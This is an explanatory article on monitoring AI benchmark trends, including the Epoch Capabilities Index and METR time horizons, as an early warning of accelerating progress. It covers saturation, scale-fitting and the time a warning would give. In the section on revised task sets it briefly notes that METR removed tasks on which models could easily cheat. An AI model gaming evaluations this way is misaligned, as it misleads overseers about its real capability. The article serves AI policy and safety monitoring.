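# Benchmark trends as an early warning of rapid AI progress, and the time a warning would give

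## What an early warning of faster AI progress is

An early warning of faster AI progress is a signal from regular testing that AI models' abilities have begun to improve faster than before. Researchers already routinely score new models on standard tests. The idea is to track those scores over time, watch for a change in the slope of the trend, and tell governments and others while they still have time to act. People disagree about how much time a warning would give and how far to trust it.

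### Benchmarks, saturation and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One benchmark might contain a few hundred chemistry exam questions, and another might contain bugs in real software for the model to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

A benchmark's tasks are fixed, so it is useful only for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a very bad one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. Scores reflect differences in ability only between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each extreme. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath,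 a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. OpenAI's far later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

Saturation is the state in which the best models score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the gap between first and fifth, $s_1 - s_5$, with the gap that chance alone might produce. For a benchmark of $n$ tasks they estimate that noise as

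$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and define a saturation index, $\exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$, which runs from 0 for well-separated models to 1 for indistinguishable ones. (The usual formula would divide by $n$ itself. They use its square root so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because they are large.) On a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, top scores between 94% and 95% give an index of about 0.91, while top scores spread from 50% to 70% give practically zero.

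Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 showed saturation, with older ones doing so more often. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this result is weak evidence. The index can also be high when the best models cluster at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a stagnated benchmark can become informative again once a new kind of model scores well above the rest.

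New and harder tests have not removed the difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Each benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, so tracking a trend over several years requires combining many of them. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale fitted to scores on many benchmarks.

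A frontier model is one that was the most capable, or nearly so, when its developer built or released it. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now. Monitors follow the frontier because companies also constantly release small, cheap models, and an average over all models would obscure progress among the most capable ones. Ho and colleagues therefore draw their main trend through only the models that set a new high at release. The definition mentions both building and release because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

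### Steady progress, a jump and an acceleration

The pace of progress is the slope of the capability trend, in index points per year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A high score from a new model can mean three different things for this pace. Suppose the best score is 100 and rises by 8 points a year. After 12 months, the trend could continue unchanged, a single model could add 7 extra points without changing the pace, or the pace could rise to 15 points a year.

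| Month | Steady progress | Jump of 7 points | Acceleration to 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 (before the event) | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 15 | 110 | 117 | 111.75 |
| 24 | 116 | 123 | 123 |
| 36 | 124 | 131 | 138 |

At month 24 the jump and the acceleration have reached the same score, and year-end figures alone show a gain of 15 points either way. They differ in the third year, when the frontier gains 8 points after the jump and another 15 under the acceleration. The acceleration matters more in the long run but is harder to notice early. At month 15 the accelerating frontier is less than two points above the steady one, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide, while the jump already looks dramatic.

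A jump is a one-off rise after which the pace may return to what it was, while an acceleration is a lasting rise in the pace. A company that trains one unusually large model can produce a jump without being able to repeat the step every few months. In practice people have to guess which one they are seeing, as they did in the spring of 2026. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and followed it two months later with Mythos, a model with striking abilities in computer hacking. Todd reviewed the evidence at the time in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that this could be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

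### Why an acceleration is feared

AI progress can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as when companies buy more chips or somebody finds a better training method. The speedup in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People worry more about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. If a model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner or is better, and that successor speeds up research further.

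Whether such a loop would keep accelerating or level off is an old argument, and the answer depends on what research needs besides labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two constraints. Testing ideas takes computing power as well as labour, so speeding up the labour alone speeds up research by much less. Each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. The help from AI therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new, faster pace, though Cotra thinks it may well grow fast enough to compound. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that better software alone could keep accelerating progress even if the stock of hardware stayed fixed. To the objection that experiments and training runs take time, it replies that past algorithmic improvements have made both more efficient and could continue to do so. That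 is a reasonable extrapolation, but it assumes that efficiency will keep improving as fast as the difficulties grow.

A monitor is useful even if this question remains unsettled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Faster progress makes waiting riskier, because capabilities improve more during each month of delay. By Cotra's account, METR has already found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

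### Warning and forecasting

Earthquake science strictly separates monitoring, which detects that something has begun, from forecasting, which is about what will come. The United States Geological Survey's page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* defines the terms. An early warning goes out after an earthquake has started, seconds or tens of seconds before the shaking reaches the people it is meant for. A forecast gives the odds of further shocks over some period. A prediction would have to name the date, place and magnitude, which nobody can yet do.

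Ho and colleagues use the same AI data to forecast progress and to look for an acceleration. Their forecast assumes that the recent pace, 0.55 units a year on their own scale, will continue for three years. To look for an acceleration, they fit a bent line instead, let the computer choose the breakpoint (the date at which the slope changes), and compare the slopes on either side. They also show that a straight line drawn in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have come out slightly too low over the following year. They deliberately chose a date close to the worst possible, so the error is weak evidence about forecasts in general, but a monitor is meant to detect the kind of change in pace that caused it.

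Earthquake warning systems can calculate when the shaking will arrive because seismic waves travel at known speeds, but governments have no comparable way to work out how long they have once AI progress speeds up. A warning about AI also includes a small forecast that the faster pace will last. Without that assumption, there would be little reason to act on the warning.

### The warning chain

A detector is only one part of a warning system. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, the definition used by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, includes communication and preparedness alongside monitoring, and makes timely action the purpose of the whole. In ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on which USGS reports, sensors detect a quake, the system checks its estimated size against a set threshold, technical partners deliver the alert, and people take cover or machines act automatically.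 The equivalent chain for AI has more links, and most of them depend on people:

1. A capability changes inside a company. A new model starts to do a good part of the research, say, and the next model is stronger than the old trend would suggest.
2. Someone measures it, either the company itself or outsiders who get access later.
3. The trend shifts, as enough new scores accumulate above the old line.
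4. The monitor raises an alarm.
5. Analysts judge the cause. They have to rule out a jump or a quirk of the tests, and then decide whether the acceleration comes from AI R&D automation or from something more ordinary, such as extra computing power.
6. Somebody with authority takes a decision.
7. The measure takes effect.

Even the fourth link can be a matter of opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

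Four intervals determine whether a warning is useful. The observation lag is the time from when a company has a model internally to when the monitor can see its scores. The detection delay runs from the first observable data after an acceleration begins to the detector's alarm. The lead time runs from an alarm that decision-makers can act on to the point by which a response must be in place. The response time is the time needed to choose a measure and put it into effect. A warning comes early enough only if the lead time is at least as long as the response time.

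In a hypothetical example, a company finishes the first model of a faster trend on 1 January, and its scores reach the monitor on 1 April, an observation lag of three months. The detector needs several more models before it raises an alarm on 1 July, a detection delay of another three months. Analysts then take until 1 September to satisfy ministers that the change is real and that AI is driving it. If a response has to be in place by 1 March, the lead time is six months. An order under existing powers that takes three months would be ready in time, but a new law that takes a year would be six months late. A better detector could recover at most three of those months by eliminating the detection delay.

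### Where the idea came from

The proposal that governments should monitor AI continuously goes back to at least 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating a measurement over time to reveal changes. Early warning was one of six uses they listed for a government capacity to do both. They wanted to anticipate a broad range of surprises, many involving products already on the market, such as facial recognition and faked video. They suggested tracking benchmarks, research papers and the inputs to AI development, and noted that inputs such as computing power might sometimes give earlier signs of important progress than test scores.

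Two of their assumptions look dated. They observed that the technologies then affecting society had been in development for well over a decade, so an attentive government could have seen them coming years ahead. They also wanted governments to study what any customer could buy, without privileged access to company information. That limit was sensible for auditing facial recognition, but if an acceleration starts inside a company, the observation lag lasts until release.

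Other parts of Whittlestone and Clark's paper have held up better. They warned that a government might set up a measuring body and then fail to connect it to decision-makers, which is a break between the fourth and sixth links of the chain. They also predicted that without public investment the private sector would pay for monitoring schemes that suited its own interests, and that surprised legislators would turn to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

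In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind made the narrower claim that benchmark scores could reveal an acceleration soon after it starts. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, then tested their detector on simulated histories in which progress suddenly sped up. Google DeepMind paid for the work, which fits the 2021 prediction about who would fund monitoring, although the code is public and anyone can check it. Epoch AI wrote in its summary that with enough future data the method could provide an early signal, "giving the world more time to respond", and that the detector reliably caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The paper also reports, though the summary does not, that the detector went off fairly often in simulated histories without an acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend investigating further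 after an alarm and combining it with other evidence.

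## How many benchmarks are combined into one measure of capability

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so tracking a longer trend usually requires several benchmarks of increasing difficulty. In mathematics, for example, GSM8K contains word problems for schoolchildren, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath includes problems up to research level.

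| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

No column gives a usable trend. GSM8K had little room left for improvement after GPT-4. Someone who followed only OTIS Mock AIME would have seen scores barely change for 15 months and then rise 70 points in seven. They could not have told whether AI progress had sped up or models had just become capable enough to answer questions of that difficulty. Counting saturated benchmarks doesn't help much either. Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead, because nobody knows the tests' relative difficulty in advance.

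The gaps in the table are another problem, since LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common. But GPT-4 was tested on GSM8K, like LLaMA-7B, and on OTIS Mock AIME, like GPT-5, so it links the two. With enough links of this kind, a statistical model can put all the AI models on one scale.

### A capability for each model and a difficulty for each test

Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Their usual solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues adapt it to AI but treat each benchmark as a single item, because many benchmarks have no public record of which questions each model got right. Their model is one equation:

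$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ should get right, from 0 to 1.
- $C_m$ is the capability of the model.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. It is high when the tasks are all about equally hard, so that a slightly better model scores much better, and low when they range from easy to very hard.
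- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score rises roughly in proportion to capability around that point, and the curve flattens towards either end.

This example assumes a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.5, and a frontier that gains 0.55 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues found.

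| Year | Capability | $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$ | Expected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | −2.2 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0 | 50% | 40 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.2 | 90% | 40 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 4.4 | 99% | 9 |

Capability rises by the same amount every year, but the score barely rises in the third. A year before the table begins, the score would have been about 1%. Anyone watching this test alone would have seen a slow start, a surge and then a plateau.

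Solving the equation for capability removes the distortion. If $s$ is the score, then

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The formula also shows why scores near 0% or 100% are of little use. On this benchmark, the difference between 98.8% and 99.5% corresponds to 0.22 units, or about five months of progress. A 0.7-point difference just above 50% corresponds to less than a week. A few faulty questions could therefore shift the estimate for a strong model by months, unless the estimate also includes results from harder benchmarks.

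### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete grid would have held. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because these would have been poorly connected to the rest. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself in a consistent way, and the other scores came from outside sources whose methods varied.

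The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares plus regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there is little data. The fit takes a few seconds. It uses no release dates or figures on computing power, so the calculation doesn't force progress to look steady over time.

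The scores alone do not uniquely determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. In the example, a capability of 3.05, a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4 predict 90%. Multiplying the capability and difficulty by ten and dividing the slope by ten still gives 90%, because $0.4 \times (30.5-25)$ is also 2.2. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues remove both ambiguities by fixing one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

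A capability of 0 therefore means only that a model would get half of WinoGrande right, and a model at 2 is not twice as capable as one at 1. Differences between scores are more useful. GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two.

A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average ($R^2$ = 0.81). But the errors tend to differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies specialise. Whether a strong coding model raises the index can therefore depend on how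 many coding tests the index includes.

The pace of 0.55 units a year has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the median pace was 0.54 and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single test, but choosing different benchmarks from the same pool can change the measured pace by about a fifth.

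### From capability units to the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation, but Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, those models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year. The conversion is approximate because the ECI uses newer data. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year.

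According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI now comes from a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number it estimates instead of a single best one. The fit allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it treats scores near 0% or 100% as less noisy than those in the middle. A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This could delay an early warning, because a new frontier model cannot appear on the trend until somebody has run it on at least four benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

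Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take two and a half years to cross that range on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a shallow slope can therefore follow the trend for longer, but one with a steep slope separates similar models better until they score near the top.

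The published intervals are wide compared with the gains between releases. Claude Fable 5, which set a new high in June 2026, had an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That was less than a point above the previous record, GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7. The interval spans almost half a year of progress at the recent pace, so a monitor can't tell from one new record whether progress has accelerated.

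Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that the absolute slope means nothing, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Any detector that looks for a bend in the ECI trend relies on changes in slope having this meaning.

### Time horizons, a measure in hours

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can do. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear criterion of success. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can and takes the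 geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. With a $\beta$ of 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

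The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. Success also varies from task to task, so the horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of every two-hour job. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. In May 2026 METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

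The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with $\ln h$ in place of capability and $\ln t$ in place of difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from AI models' scores. A time horizon is therefore in units of time, which people understand.

Ho and colleagues checked how closely the two measures agree. They took the models with a METR time horizon, used a random 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median was 0.62, so the combined scale did better than a typical single test. The line gives the horizon in minutes as

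$$h = e^{3.69\,C_m-4.58}$$

For GPT-5 it predicts about three hours, which is reasonably close to METR's figure.

The formula also converts the pace of progress into a doubling time for the horizon. A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by $e^{3.69\times0.55}\approx 7.6$, which is 2.9 doublings, or one about every four months. The paper's main text gives the doubling time as five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives four, which matches the formula. The confidence interval for the pace corresponds to a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its rule of thumb was that five points correspond to one doubling. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling time of a little over four months.

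METR's own measurements show somewhat faster growth. METR (2026) reports that horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days (about 3.6 months) on its original tasks and every 89 days (about 2.9 months) on an enlarged set. These doubling times are shorter than four months partly because the 0.55 figure also includes 2023, when progress was slower.

### Putting people on the scale

A minister cannot tell from an index value of 150 what a model can do. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make Ho and colleagues' scale more meaningful by adding human results to it. Its researchers collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted the test-takers into groups and included each group in the fit as if it were another AI model.

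| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The order looks sensible only because the researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. These were mostly tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles, which people find easy and AI models have found hard. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

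This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests and done very well on them. The fit estimates difficulty from AI scores, and it gives much credit for success on these tests. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions for specialists, people with doctoral training in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers filled in estimates for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, who still seemed to be rated too high.

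There is also little data. Most groups had between two and four scores, and some of those came from very few people. The "skilled generalist" score on a hard mathematics test comes from one doctoral student in computer science. The Lab cautions that a model at expert level on these tests can't necessarily replace an expert at work. The results support the narrower conclusion that frontier models have overtaken specialists on many closed technical questions. They also show that the order in which tasks get harder is different for AI models and people, so a capability index for AI does not measure human-like intelligence in general.

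### Whether the scale has a natural unit

Unlike length and weight, capability has no unit that is independent of who is being measured. A sceptic can argue that this undermines any claim of acceleration. If nobody knows whether the step from 140 to 150 is as large as the step from 130 to 140, a bend in the trend line may come from the scale instead of from AI.

Whether time horizons show accelerating progress depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose that a horizon doubles three times a year, growing from 1 hour to 8, 64 and then 512 hours over three years. The pace is constant in doublings, but the yearly gains in hours are 7, 56 and 448, so progress measured in hours is accelerating sharply. METR has good reasons to plot the logarithm, as an exponential curve fits its results much better than a straight line in hours, but a good fit doesn't prove that a doubling is the true unit of capability.

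The ECI has a less visible version of the same problem, because the spacing of its points depends on the S-curve. Under the logistic function, going from 90% to 99% on a benchmark counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, under which the first step counts for less than a quarter as much as the second. The two curves fit the data about equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the straight line, so we can't tell from the scores which spacing is right. The choice of curve has a limited effect as long as each model has several scores in the middle range, where the two curves are similar.

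A partial reply comes from elementary calculus. Let $x$ be capability in its true unit, supposing that one exists, and let the index be some increasing function of it, $y=f(x)$. The pace on the index is then

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=f'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

If the scale stretches smoothly, $f'(x)$ changes only gradually, so steady progress can look like a gentle curve on the index. A sharp bend requires an abrupt change in either real progress or the scale itself. When the pace of real progress changes abruptly, the pace on the index changes by the same factor at that moment, because $f'(x)$ is the same just before and just after.

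The objection then depends on whether the scale itself bends sharply, which could plausibly happen where one generation of tests gives way to the next. Suppose that true capability rises steadily by 10 points a year, but the newer tests stretch each true point to 1.5 points on the index. When the frontier reached the newer tests, the index would speed up from 10 points a year to 15, even though the true rate of progress had not changed. The slopes $\alpha_b$ are meant to correct for such stretching, but they can do this only if enough models have informative scores on both generations.

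That overlap is uneven. In Epoch AI's data for the three mathematics tests, only five models took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored above 80% on GSM8K and none scored above 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so their scores give almost no information about how the two tests' scales relate, and other benchmarks have to link them. OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath are much better connected, with several models scoring between 10% and 90% on both. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, which is also when their fitted trend bends. Many of the new tests rewarded long chains of reasoning, just as companies began to train models to produce them. The bend may still be real, but the change in benchmarks could also explain it.

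Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizons is weaker support than it seems. They use different tasks, which makes them partly independent, but they test many of the same models on similar skills, especially software and technical reasoning. METR's tasks also come from several collections, with short tasks from one source and long ones from others. If new reasoning-heavy tests exaggerate the progress of reasoning models, both measures could show a false acceleration at about the same time. The $R^2$ of 0.85 doesn't exclude this, since any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. METR's doubling time also fell from 109 to 89 days when METR revised its tasks, so the measured pace rose by about a fifth without any change in the models.

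To test whether a change of pace comes from a bend in the scale, analysts can refit the index on a fixed set of older and newer benchmarks that many models have been tested on, and see whether the change remains. They can also check the trends of developers behind the frontier. A bend in the scale occurs at a particular level of capability, so it should appear in each developer's trend when its models reach that level, while a general acceleration should appear at about the same date for everyone. The second check is imperfect because rivals copy each other's methods and newer models at every level are also tested on newer benchmarks.

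Some conclusions don't depend on the spacing of the scale. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5's level of 150 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives the same eight months, although each score is still uncertain.

| Conclusion | With a new zero and unit | With any smooth, increasing change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Holds | Holds |
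| GLM-5.1 reached GPT-5's level eight months later | Holds | Holds |
| The pace changed abruptly in a certain month | Holds | Holds |
| The pace this year was twice last year's | Holds | May fail |
| Progress is gradually speeding up | Holds | May fail |
| GPT-5 is twice as capable as GPT-4 | Fails | Fails |

Monitors can therefore report an abrupt change in pace more confidently than they can report its size. In practice, they have to compare slopes over many months on either side of a breakpoint, while the frontier moves through different parts of the scale. A finding that progress has "doubled" always depends partly on the assumption that an index point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. This assumption is riskier for a slow acceleration than for a sudden one, because smooth stretching of the scale can imitate or hide a slow acceleration.

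## Why benchmark scores can misstate the pace of progress

Even on a well-built scale, errors in the underlying scores distort the pace of progress, but only if those errors change over time. An index that always rated models five points too high would still have the correct slope. If it were instead accurate until the end of 2025 and five points too high from then on, it would show a false jump worth more than four months of progress at the recent pace. A monitor gets a false alarm when scores begin to rise faster than ability, and misses an acceleration when scores begin to fall behind.

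### Ceilings

A saturated benchmark hides accelerations in AI progress. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that they can't score much higher by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Time horizons can also misstate progress, because METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails at some of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

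In May 2026 METR published a time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure, and on the same day METR posted its notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at one doubling every 89 days, so the estimate was compatible with either a sharp acceleration or a slowdown.

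Near a benchmark's ceiling, time horizons can overstate or understate progress. One extra success on a very long task can raise the estimate by hours and look like an acceleration. A model that could complete much longer tasks than the benchmark contains would get about the same estimate as one that can only just complete the longest ones.

Some evidence suggests that METR's tasks understated progress in early 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, called this much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was only part of the reason, since Cotra did not take the number literally. AI agents had also done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect, but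 Cotra considered them better than a naive reading of the measured horizons would suggest.

Longer tasks raise a benchmark's ceiling, but having people attempt them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take several weeks off for it. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and was already using estimates for the rest.

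METR extended its tests again in November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, which are harder to score. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. The update also uses a separate statistical index, the MCI, so METR no longer relies on time horizons alone.

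### Revised task sets

Replacing old tasks can itself change the measured trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It removed or changed tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. These changes were sensible, but they moved the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions.

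| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. The new tasks also cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which means horizons grow about seventeenfold a year instead of tenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

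Joining results from two task sets can cause a false alarm. METR had to join them for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not retest. The joined trend had the same overall doubling time as before, 196 days, but fitted a straight line slightly less well. A detector that looks for bends in the trend could register such a join as an acceleration, and a revision in the other direction could hide a real acceleration. Running the new tasks on the old models too would reduce this risk, but METR managed to do so for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

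The mix of tasks can also bend a trend without any revision. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ the system's ability and $t$ the human time. METR's assumption is that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose any smooth curve that never falls, and this predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold.

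If progress were steady, measured horizons would grow too fast while the frontier crossed the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards. By Lee's figures, the frontier was at 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, so part of the measured growth in those years may not reflect real progress. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, when the horizon still doubled about every three and a half months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

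### Training towards the test

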